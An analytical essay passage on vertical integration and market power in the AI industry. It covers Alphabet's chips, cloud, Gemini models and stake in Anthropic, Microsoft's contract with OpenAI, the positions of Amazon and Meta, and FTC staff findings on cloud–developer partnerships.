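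The map is more useful for seeing which companies recur across layers. Cen and colleagues sort the network into clusters of closely linked organisations and rank organisations by their links to other clusters. They do this separately for computing, data and models. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI rank in the top ten on all three lists. But a company can make the computing list by buying chips as well as by selling them, so the lists do not show who controls a layer.

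### When the same firms hold several layers

Suppose an industry has three layers (cloud computing, models and distribution) with four equal firms in each. Every firm has 25% of its layer, so each layer has an HHI of 4 × 625 = 2,500. That score is the same whether twelve separate firms each operate in one layer or the same four firms operate in all three.

A simple way to tell these cases apart is to count the firms that hold at least 10% of every layer.

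| Arrangement | Separate firms | HHI of each layer | Firms with at least 10% of every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different firms in each layer | 12 | 2,500 | 0 |
| One firm in all three layers, nine firms in one layer each | 10 | 2,500 | 1 |
| The same four firms in every layer | 4 | 2,500 | 4 |

Eight mergers would turn the first arrangement into the last. None of them would change any layer's HHI, because no two merging firms would be in the same layer.

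With twelve separate firms, a new model developer could rent computing and reach the public without depending on a competitor. Four integrated firms would own every cloud and every gateway, so the developer would have to depend on a competitor for both. The count shows how many firms could favour their own products in every layer, but not whether they do.

The count is also sensitive to the 10% threshold. A firm with 60% of two layers and 9% of the third is excluded, while a firm with 10% of all three is included. Reporting each firm's smallest share would avoid this abrupt cutoff. The choice of layers matters even more. If lithography were a fourth layer, the count would be zero in every arrangement unless ASML also held 10% of each of the other three.

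The figures above are not enough to fill in this table for the real industry. Epoch AI's chip data stop at the end of 2025, Akimitsu's model shares come from one platform in July 2026, and Akimitsu has no index for distribution. Completing the table would require shares for the same period in every layer. Chip and data centre shares would have to include capacity that companies use themselves, and model shares would have to cover consumer apps and direct sales to businesses. For distribution, someone would have to measure how many people reach an assistant through each operating system, browser or office program, and how often they switch away from the default.

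The count would also need a rule about ownership. If the rule counted Anthropic's share of the model layer as Amazon's because of Amazon's minority stake, Amazon might pass the 10% line without controlling what Anthropic does. If only whole ownership counted, SpaceX and Tesla would count as unrelated despite Musk's position in both. It would be safer to publish one count for outright ownership, another that groups companies under a controlling shareholder, and a third that adds minority stakes and long contracts. Each would need a separate version for China, where export controls and national rules give customers a different set of suppliers.

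## Alphabet: chips, cloud, models and users inside one company

Alphabet would probably appear in every version of that count, because it fully owns its main operation in each layer. It designs TPUs, rents and sells them through Google Cloud, trains Gemini on them and puts Gemini into products that billions of people already use. Advertising pays for much of this. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Search brought in $63.4 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

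### What a TPU does and who can have one

Training or running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two 256-by-256 tables takes nearly 17 million multiplications, but the tables hold only about 131,000 numbers, each used 256 times. Fetching a number from memory takes much longer than multiplying it, so a TPU contains a grid of small arithmetic units that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. This lets the chip fetch a number once and use it many times. Nvidia's GPUs have circuits for the same job but also keep general-purpose hardware that suits graphics and scientific computing. Google gave up some of that flexibility to devote more of the chip to multiplication.

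The current generation consists of the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. The two jobs place different demands on a chip. During inference, a model writes its reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time and has to read its stored numbers from memory again for each token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Google shares the design work with Broadcom and MediaTek, and TSMC manufactures the chips.

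At the end of 2025, Google held around 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. TPUs provide about three-quarters of Google's share, while all the other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI's median estimate for Google's TPUs is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of a little over 5 million for Google. Epoch AI considers its conversion between chips most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit, so the 25% is a better guide to how much Google can train than to how many users it can serve.

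For most of their history, TPUs ran only in Google's own data centres, where customers could rent them. In 2026 Google began to sell the hardware, though it still kept most of it, as Ghoshal (2026) reported in July in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* covers one customer, Meta, which also competes with Google. Oracle will offer both versions of the eighth generation in its own cloud from 2027, Parekh writes, and OpenAI plans to buy TPUs too. OpenAI's plan is the least certain of these, because the company rented some TPUs in 2025, signed a new deal with Nvidia soon afterwards and then said that it had no current plans to use Google's chips.

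Alphabet said these sales contributed meaningfully to its cloud growth in the third quarter but gave no figure. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told investors that customers buy a whole system (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). The system includes storage, networking and the compilers that translate a developer's code into instructions for the chip.

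Google has less control over chips it sells than over chips it rents out. It can let a rental contract lapse and give the capacity to someone else, including its own researchers, but a TPU sold to Meta stays in Meta's building. Google keeps some influence over buyers through software updates and the supply of later generations, though this works slowly. Outside sales also make Google's share of computing power harder to track, since its chips could become more common while the share it owns falls.

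### Google Cloud and its order book

Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 24% of Alphabet's total. Its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, Xinhua reports, or about 27% of Alphabet's. Until recently, the cloud was useful to Google mainly as a place to put its chips. It is now a large business that would lose money if Google treated outside customers badly.

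Cloud customers often sign contracts that run for years, and a supplier's backlog is the part it has yet to deliver. Google Cloud's backlog nearly doubled in the first quarter to more than $460 billion, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). It reached $514 billion in the second quarter. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports a third-quarter backlog of $567.7 billion for Alphabet as a whole. That total includes a $16.8 billion order from Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns.

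In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), lists Pfizer, Roche, Deutsche Börse, the Korean internet company Kakao, and the AI developers World Labs and Ineffable Intelligence among the users of the company's AI hardware. Nearly 500 cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the previous year. OpenAI has announced that its models will also be available on Google Cloud.

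Anthropic is a far larger customer than an ordinary company. It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, according to its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If nearly all of that counts towards the backlog, it makes up about a fifth of the total. Anthropic signed the agreement in March, and the backlog grew by roughly $220 billion that quarter. The minimum could explain about half of that growth, although the two companies have since amended the agreement and Alphabet does not name the customer in its accounts.

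### The Gemini models

Google had begun training Gemini 4 by July 2026, and Pichai described the first stage as the company's most ambitious yet. At that point Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing, and Google had just announced two models in its cheaper Flash series. Pichai attributed the strong demand for that series to its balance of performance and cost. Google's model APIs were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Google also gives away Gemma, a family of smaller models that can run on a user's own device. Gemma models have had more than 900 million downloads.

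Designing its own chips helps Google keep down the cost of running these models. A low price could reflect those savings or a decision to sell a model cheaply and recover the money elsewhere, and it is impossible to tell which from prices alone.

Google's rivals have kept growing even though Google owns more computing power than anyone else. Anthropic rents most of its computing and has trained models on Google's chips. Sean reports that its revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about 47% from the previous quarter. This shows that a lab can compete without owning its hardware, though sales don't directly measure a model's quality.

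### Preinstalled, default or chosen

Google can bring Gemini to people in several ways, which differ in how much the user decides. It can preinstall the app, so it is already on the phone at purchase. It can make Gemini the default, which opens when the user has made no choice. It can also build Gemini into a product people already use, and those people may not think of themselves as using a chatbot.

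Search does this on the largest scale. Google places AI Overviews, which are short answers written by Gemini, above the links on many results pages, without the user asking for them. AI Mode, where the user can hold a conversation, has passed a billion monthly users. That figure used to be a fairly good measure of how many people chose to use AI Mode, because they had to go to it themselves. Google has since merged AI Mode with AI Overviews, so later figures will be harder to interpret.

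Gemini is the default assistant on many new Android phones and opens when the user holds down a button, though the user can choose another in the settings. iPhone owners have to download the Gemini app, although Apple also uses Gemini for its own assistant, Siri. The app's billion users include both people who sought it out and people whose phones came with it as the default.

Chrome comes with most Android phones, but people who use it on a Windows computer or a Mac generally had to install it before Google's default settings could influence them. In Workspace, Google's office software, Gemini is built into Gmail and Docs, and the employer usually decides whether staff may use it. YouTube has a feature that answers questions about the video on the screen. More than 140 million people used it in June 2026, a small part of YouTube's audience.

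Payment would be better evidence of choice. Alphabet had 350 million paid subscriptions early in 2026, but it said the main reasons were YouTube and its storage service, Google One. The total therefore shows little about how many people would pay for Gemini by itself.

Regulators have objected to this kind of distribution before. The European Commission fined Google in 2018, partly for requiring phone manufacturers to preinstall Search and Chrome if they wanted its app store. Google paid the $5.2 billion fine eight years later, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's account of Alphabet's quarterly report. In 2025, a US federal court barred Google from making its distribution deals exclusive.

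Wide distribution has not always won users for Google. It connected its social network, Google+, to Gmail and YouTube, but closed the consumer version in 2019 after admitting that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds. Chatbots are a more important example. OpenAI had no phone operating system, browser or search engine when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and Google had all three, but ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot. Parameter puts ChatGPT's share of chatbot visits at 50%, down from 66% in July 2025, and Gemini's at 22%.

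These shares come from a weak source, and they count only chatbot visits, which leaves out the AI answers in Search, where Google's advantage is greatest. The direction of change still seems believable. Gemini improved over the same period that Google placed it more prominently, so the fall in ChatGPT's share does not show whether quality or placement mattered more. Google+ suggests that prominent placement achieves little when people do not want the product. But Gemini is good enough for many ordinary questions, and for those, being one button away may matter a lot.

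### Two requests on one phone

A user might type the same question about the train from Lyon to Turin into Gemini on a Samsung Android phone.

| Step | Who gets money | Who sees the question | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and Android | Samsung, from the buyer | Google, through its app | Samsung could favour another assistant on new phones, and the user can switch |
| Mobile network | The operator, from the user | Google, since encryption hides the text from the operator | The operator, within the law |
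| App and model | Google, if the user subscribes | Google | Google |
| Data centre | The electricity supplier and any landlord, from Google | Google | The supplier or landlord, within their contracts |
| TPU | Google's design partner, TSMC and the memory makers, from Google | Google | Any of them could withhold new chips, but not switch off this one |

Once the question leaves the phone, Google alone decides whether to answer it. The outside suppliers have power over how many questions Google will be able to answer in a year or two. If Gemini looks up the timetable on a railway's website, the railway may gain only when the user clicks through to the site. If the user had asked in Search, Google might also have shown an advertisement next to the answer.

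Now the same user opens Claude and asks the same question. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, so any of these chips could process the request. Suppose a TPU does.

| Step | Who gets money | Who sees the question | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, Android and app store | Samsung, and Google if the user subscribes through its store | Anthropic, through its app | Google could remove the app from its store |
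| App and model | Anthropic, if the user subscribes | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| TPU rented from Google Cloud | Google, from Anthropic | Google hosts the machine, but encryption and contract terms limit what it can read | Google, within the contract |
| TPU leased from Broadcom | Broadcom, from Anthropic | Whoever runs the data centre hosts the machine, under similar limits | Broadcom, within the lease |

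A single request uses only one of the last two routes. Google can own the phone's software and rent out the chip that processes the request, while a competitor provides the model. Even without reading the conversation, Google learns that the user has installed Claude, and how much computing Anthropic uses in Google's cloud and when.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unusual agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of the chip rent as notes, a type of loan, instead of cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent grows to about $1.09 billion after a year. Anthropic blacked out the chip prices in the public contracts, so outsiders can't work out how Google and Broadcom divide the income from a leased TPU.

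Companies can also buy Claude through Google Cloud, in which case Anthropic contracts with the customer directly and pays Google a fee for the sale. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, reports that Anthropic pays such fees to cloud companies on nearly half of its sales. Google may therefore earn money when a customer picks Claude over Gemini, and again when Claude runs on a TPU.

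### Supplier, shareholder and competitor

The size of Anthropic's commitment to TPUs depends on which spending is counted. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's cloud services from April 2026 to July 2033, but has not said how much of that will go on TPUs. It has also agreed to $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, which will supply about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity between 2027 and 2031, according to inter.capital. Anthropic expects to spend a further $125 to $150 billion on additional TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery from 2028 to 2031.

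Parekh added up slightly older figures and got roughly $400 billion. That total reasonably reflects how much Anthropic has staked on one family of chips, but it is a poor estimate of what Google will receive, because Broadcom collects the lease payments and the last part depends on how much capacity its suppliers deliver and on what terms.

Google is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Fortune (2026) reported in June that it held about 14%, worth around $135 billion at the valuation of the time. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026), all of Alphabet's holdings in private companies equal about 31% of its annual revenue in its accounts. That comes to some $125 billion, less than the reported value of the Anthropic stake alone, so either the stake was a little smaller or Alphabet valued part of it at an older price. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 at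 a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). If Google still owned 14% then, its stake was worth about $210 billion.

These shares carry no vote except where the law requires one, and an agreement limits Google to 14.99% of Anthropic. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Google can waive that limit. More non-voting shares would still not let Google choose Anthropic's directors.

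Google's conditional funding of Anthropic gives it a different kind of influence. Google bought about $10 billion of preferred shares under an agreement signed in March, and Zinner writes that Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more until the end of 2030. Other accounts, including Rijo's, put the conditional part at $30 billion. The conditional money depends on Anthropic's revenue and on certain agreements with other computing suppliers, and Google can defer some of it if Anthropic misses its revenue targets. Google could also buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price, which would reduce the later funding, but it had not reported doing so by November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

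**Google's leverage over Anthropic.** The minimum payment averages about $16.5 billion a year over the contract, roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's annualized spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic, a rival of Google, would find it very hard to leave because it can't end the agreement unless Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, and it owes the minimum even if it uses less capacity. By contrast, either side will be able to cancel Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

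Google might not gain from cutting Anthropic off. At Google Cloud's average profit margin of 36.2%, $16.5 billion of revenue yields about $6 billion of profit. To replace that profit at the same margin, Gemini would have to win $16.5 billion a year from Anthropic's customers, or about 24% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

But Google also owns part of Anthropic. If Anthropic lost 24% of its revenue and its share price fell in proportion, a 14% stake would lose around $50 billion. So even if a refusal broke even for Google's own businesses, it would leave Google much poorer on paper. Computing power is so scarce that Google might rent the same TPUs to someone else within days, which would save most of the $6 billion but none of the $50 billion.

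This calculation is rough because it applies an average margin to a customer that has probably negotiated a better price, and it values the stake at its first-day price. It also leaves out what Google might think a weaker Anthropic would be worth to it in ten years. Even so, it suggests that outright refusal is the least likely use of Google's position. Putting Anthropic behind Gemini in the queue for the newest TPUs would cost Google little and be hard for outsiders to notice. Anthropic can partly protect itself by moving work between four kinds of chip, if its other suppliers have spare capacity. The conditional funding is a weaker threat, because Anthropic already held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing.

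**Google's dependence on Anthropic.** Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the $16.5 billion is about 4% of Alphabet's total revenue. Alphabet's search business could absorb a loss of that size. But the sum is also about 13% of Google Cloud's revenue at its third-quarter pace, and investors value the cloud business largely for its growth. Alphabet has also told investors about a $567.7 billion backlog, which gives it reasons to keep its largest customers healthy.

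To pay its computing suppliers, Anthropic relies on customers who can leave their contracts more easily than it can leave its own. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, often under contracts that let them cut back or stop at short notice. Anthropic owes its computing suppliers $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though its cash and unused credit would cover it twice.

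If AI spending fell sharply, Google's stake in Anthropic would lose value. At the same time, Anthropic's minimum payments would be harder to collect, and Google would own data centres full of TPUs that other customers might not want either. Ordinary suppliers to a struggling company face only part of this loss.

Ending the relationship would hurt both companies, but it would hurt Anthropic more. Anthropic would lose a large part of its computing, which no other supplier could replace quickly. Google would lose one very big customer and a great deal of paper wealth, but would still have Search, YouTube and Gemini. The relationship gives Google influence over how fast Anthropic can grow, but the published terms show no sign that Google has a say in what Anthropic builds.

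### Factories, money and rationed chips

Google's TPUs depend on TSMC and on three memory makers, all of which have other customers, including Nvidia. Google's new hardware business adds to demand on these suppliers, because a TPU for Oracle uses the same factory time and memory as a TPU for Gemini.

Alphabet has tried to secure its supplies through long-term contracts. Rijo counts $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for chips, servers, electricity, video rights and other things. Alphabet has also signed $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have yet to begin. These contracts make a shortage less likely, but Alphabet will still have to pay if demand is lower than expected.

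Its need for power has also led Alphabet to take on other companies' risks. It has given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar support for data centres and power equipment that belong to others. If a data centre's tenant stops paying, Alphabet may have to pay instead. This support brings capacity into use sooner than Google could build it alone, but it also exposes Alphabet to an AI slump through buildings it doesn't own.

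Money has become a limit even for Alphabet. It invested $51.4 billion in buildings and equipment in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its free cash flow, the cash left after such investment, was negative by $9.1 billion, compared with $5.9 billion in the previous quarter. It raised $84.8 billion by selling new shares in June. Alphabet expects to invest $195 to $205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027. Its share price fell by more than 11% after it published these results, but other shareholders have little say because the founders hold shares with extra votes.

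Search has to keep growing to support all this, and the signs are mixed. Pichai said in October that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, and he credited AI. But paid clicks rose by only 8%, against 11% over the first nine months, and growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. People may be asking Google more questions that are less likely to lead to purchases, or finding answers without clicking. One quarter is too short to tell, but if the pattern lasts, Gemini will be weakening the search business that funds it.

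Google must also decide who gets its chips. In July, Pichai called the company "supply constrained" while it was training Gemini 4 and signing up cloud customers at more than twice the previous year's rate. A TPU that serves a bank or a rival lab can't train Gemini at the same time. The cloud division can easily make its case for the chips, because a customer's rent appears in the next quarterly report while the benefit of a longer training run is uncertain. Gemini's developers can argue that if Google's models fall behind, its cloud business will be like its competitors'.

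A company that only rents out computing or only trains models would not have this argument. Because Alphabet owns both businesses, its leadership has the advantage of being able to settle it with one decision. Each long contract limits that decision, though. Google can't easily take back the capacity it has promised to Anthropic until 2033, even if it might badly need it for a later Gemini model.

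## Microsoft, Amazon and Meta: layers owned, rented and held through investments

Alphabet's management can decide who gets chips when its researchers and cloud customers want the same ones. Microsoft and Amazon also own large cloud businesses, but the best-known models they sell come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have to settle many such decisions by contract. Meta trains its own models and reaches billions of people through its apps, but it rents part of its computing, some of it from Google.

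### Microsoft

Microsoft's cloud services brought in $63.9 billion between July and September 2026, 30% more than a year earlier, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. That figure includes sales of online versions of Word, Outlook and other office programs, so it is not comparable with Amazon's cloud revenue. Azure, the part that rents out computing, grew by 48%. Business customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of services that Microsoft had yet to deliver.

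The office suite, Microsoft 365, is also Microsoft's best route to users. Microsoft has built its assistant, Copilot, into these programs and Windows, and charges businesses extra for the full version. In January 2026 it told investors it had 15 million paid Copilot seats, against more than 450 million paid seats for the office suite. That is about 3%, so building Copilot into the software had not persuaded most employers to buy the full version.

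Microsoft has made much less progress in chips. It announced its first AI chip, Maia 100, in 2023 and has since followed it with Maia 200. On a January 2026 call with investors, transcribed in Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, executives said that Maia 200 could lower the cost of newer kinds of AI work and that Microsoft would keep working with Nvidia and AMD. Epoch AI leaves Maia out of its chip counts, so it is hard to say how much of Azure's AI work runs on Maia.

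Microsoft also trains its own frontier models, under the name MAI. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, describes them as a way to compete directly with OpenAI, which Microsoft's contract now allows.

Microsoft still depends heavily on OpenAI, as a customer as well as a supplier. OpenAI brought it $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 11% of the total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface computers. OpenAI had brought in $24.1 billion in the year to June, according to the annual report cited in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026), so the third-quarter figure was about two-thirds above that year's quarterly average. Corden (2026) puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI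 revenue at around 70%. By comparison, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about 4% of Alphabet's revenue.

Microsoft's shares fell by more than 3% in early December after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled below its internal target, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026).

### What Microsoft's contract with OpenAI covers

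Microsoft has promised OpenAI a total of $13 billion and had paid $11.8 billion of it by March 2026, according to a post on bubbles.town about Microsoft's quarterly report. The current terms come from two agreements. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Microsoft (2025) announced that it held roughly 27% of the corporation, a stake then worth about $135 billion. The companies amended their contract again in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

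The table compares Microsoft's rights with those a full owner of OpenAI would have. The rows on research and hardware follow the October agreement because the April announcement did not mention those terms.

| What an owner could do | What Microsoft can do |
|---|---|
| Use OpenAI's models in its own products | The same, until 2032 |
| Use the model weights and the code that runs them | The same, under its licence |
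| Use OpenAI's confidential research methods | The same, until 2030 or until experts confirm artificial general intelligence, if that is sooner |
| Use designs for OpenAI's consumer devices | Nothing |
| Keep all the profit | Benefit from a stake of about 27%, and collect a capped share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030 |
| Stop other clouds from selling the models | Nothing since April 2026, though new products normally come to Azure first |
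| Choose OpenAI's computing suppliers | Hold it to a $250 billion Azure order, but not match or block other suppliers' offers |
| Decide what OpenAI trains and who runs it | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's influence |

Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's technology come closest to ownership. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, quote him in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Without OpenAI, Microsoft could keep running and adapting the existing models, but would find it harder to produce their successors because it has no claim on OpenAI's staff.

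The biggest difference between Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and outright ownership is control. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's board, so Microsoft could not replace the directors even if every other investor agreed.

OpenAI pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue, which adds to the cost of every sale, like the second markup in Spengler's argument. But the payments now stop at a fixed total. Suppose the share were 10% and the cap 50. OpenAI would reach the cap after 500 of sales. If it expected to sell 1,000 by 2030, one more sale would not change the total it owed, so the payments would give it no reason to raise prices. A cap that OpenAI expects to reach is therefore close to a fixed fee. Microsoft did not announce the real percentage or the cap.

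Before April, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were to end once a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. According to Quartz (2026), the payments no longer depend on that judgement. This removed OpenAI's financial incentive to declare AGI early and Microsoft's to dispute it.

### Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had revenue of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39% more than a year earlier and about 1.5 times Google Cloud's revenue. AWS made up less than a quarter of Amazon's sales but 63% of its operating profit, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

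Amazon expects to invest $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Most of this is for data centres, but it also covers robots and satellites. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in.

Amazon has gone further than Microsoft with its own chips. In 2015 it bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs for a reported $370 million, and that team now designs Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had installed 1.4 million second-generation chips, called Trainium2, and that they handled most of the inference on Bedrock, its service for using many companies' models through one account.

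Bedrock's figures don't show that Trainium does most of the AI work at AWS, because they leave out the many customers who rent machines directly and run their own software on them, often on Nvidia chips. Anthropic also accounts for much of Trainium's use. More than 500,000 of the 1.4 million chips, over a third, were in Project Rainier, a cluster on which Anthropic trains Claude.

Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS from late 2027, according to 鲍 (2026) in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* ("Cash flow 'burned through'! The Amazon call"). Google began selling its TPUs in 2026, about a year earlier.

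Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, reportedly for non-voting shares. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* reports that Amazon recorded a paper gain of $9.5 billion on the investment in one quarter of 2025, which is more than it had put in.

Anthropic's supply contract with AWS is now much larger than Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Belcourt, a site that summarises earnings calls, puts their 2026 agreement at more than $100 billion. That is consistent with the totals from Anthropic's listing documents. Rijo counts $269 billion of computing contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google's minimum is $121.3 billion, which leaves almost $148 billion for the other two. If the whole AWS agreement counts towards AWS's $578 billion backlog, Anthropic accounts for at least 17% of that backlog.

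Anthropic gives Amazon evidence that Trainium chips can train a leading model, which Amazon would struggle to buy elsewhere. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

Amazon's own models are weaker than the models it sells for other companies. On December 1, 2026, it released Ergo, whose weights anyone can download. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much to run.

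Giving away a model makes more sense for Amazon than it would for Anthropic, which depends on revenue from its models. Anyone who runs Ergo needs computing power, which AWS sells. Other clouds can run Ergo too, so Amazon can't keep rivals from offering it. Ergo may give Amazon some bargaining power over Anthropic, though probably only for routine work, since customers with hard programming tasks have good reason to pay for the extra 20 points.

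Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that he expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of work within two or three years, and that most customers will use several of them (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Jassy has an interest in making this forecast, because a company without a leading model does best if there is no single leader. If he is right, though, Amazon can earn from whichever model its customers choose.

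Amazon reaches consumers mainly through its shop and its Alexa voice assistant. Rufus, the shop's assistant, had 250 million users in 2025, according to a call summary by VectorShift, but people who use it to choose products may never think to ask it about other subjects. Alexa answers a wider range of questions, but Amazon used Anthropic's Claude when it rebuilt Alexa, according to a 2024 press report that the FTC staff cite. Amazon has no widely used phone operating system, browser or office suite where it could place a general assistant.

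### Meta

Meta is much stronger in distribution. About 3.5 billion people a day used Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or its other apps in late 2025. It trains its own models and has built an assistant into these apps. In 2026 it launched Muse, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

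That is about one in forty residents of the two countries. It is a small share of Meta's audience, but a better sign of interest than most figures for built-in assistants, because people had to set up an account. People also have to trust an agent more than a chatbot, since it may handle their messages and money.

Meta doesn't own the phones people use its apps on. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Apple or Google could restrict Muse on phones in a similar way, for example by limiting its access to other apps.

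Meta's own chips are called MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator). Meta first developed them to choose which posts and advertisements to show, a huge and steady task that suits a specialised chip. It has installed hundreds of thousands of them, but has relied mostly on Nvidia and AMD chips for its largest models, and it now uses Google's TPUs as well.

Meta also rents computing capacity. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, disclosed in September 2025 that Meta had committed to spend up to $14.2 billion with it by the end of 2031. A month earlier, press reports had put Meta's six-year contract with Google at more than $10 billion. Meta gets capacity sooner by renting than by building, and the provider bears some of the risk that the chips will soon be out of date.

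Meta has no cloud business comparable to Azure or AWS, which matters most if it builds more computing capacity than it needs. One cloud company told FTC staff that if an AI partner failed to pay, it could resell the infrastructure it had built for that partner or use it internally. Meta could use spare capacity internally, but it has no large group of cloud customers to buy the rest. It also has no cloud revenue to offset the cost of its models, so advertising has to pay for almost everything.

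Meta can change its models or release them to users without anyone's consent. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes, so the other shareholders can't stop it. Microsoft and Amazon have larger AI businesses but less freedom to change or release the models those businesses depend on.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The companies supplied documents until September of that year, and the FTC's staff published their findings in January 2025. The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. They removed or disguised confidential details, so many findings refer to "at least one" partnership without naming it.

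Microsoft was publicly OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but other terms were less visible. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own API before offering it on its partner's cloud, or keep a better version on its API to attract customers. A term like this lets rivals keep selling the model, but it takes away the developer's best means of winning customers from its partner.

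The cloud companies' control rights varied. Some could consult or advise the developer's managers, and at least one was entitled to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024.

Access to information may have mattered more. One cloud company could see its partner's weekly revenue trends. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Some partners placed engineers in each other's teams, and one company described these employees as the main way technical knowledge moved between the companies. A cloud company would not normally get all this from a customer, though an outright owner would expect it.

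The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. In 2023, for example, Amazon committed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion with AWS over five years. The FTC staff call this circular spending. It reduces the investor's risk because part of the investment comes back as revenue. The developers' cloud use also took up scarce chips. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods.

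Since then, the exclusive terms have weakened and the spending commitments have grown. In a single agreement, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it match any rival's offer to supply computing. Anthropic's commitment to AWS is at least 25 times what it promised in 2023, and its commitment to Google is of similar size. These minimums tie the labs to their suppliers. A lab that owes AWS $100 billion can still sign with another cloud, but it has to find extra money to do so.

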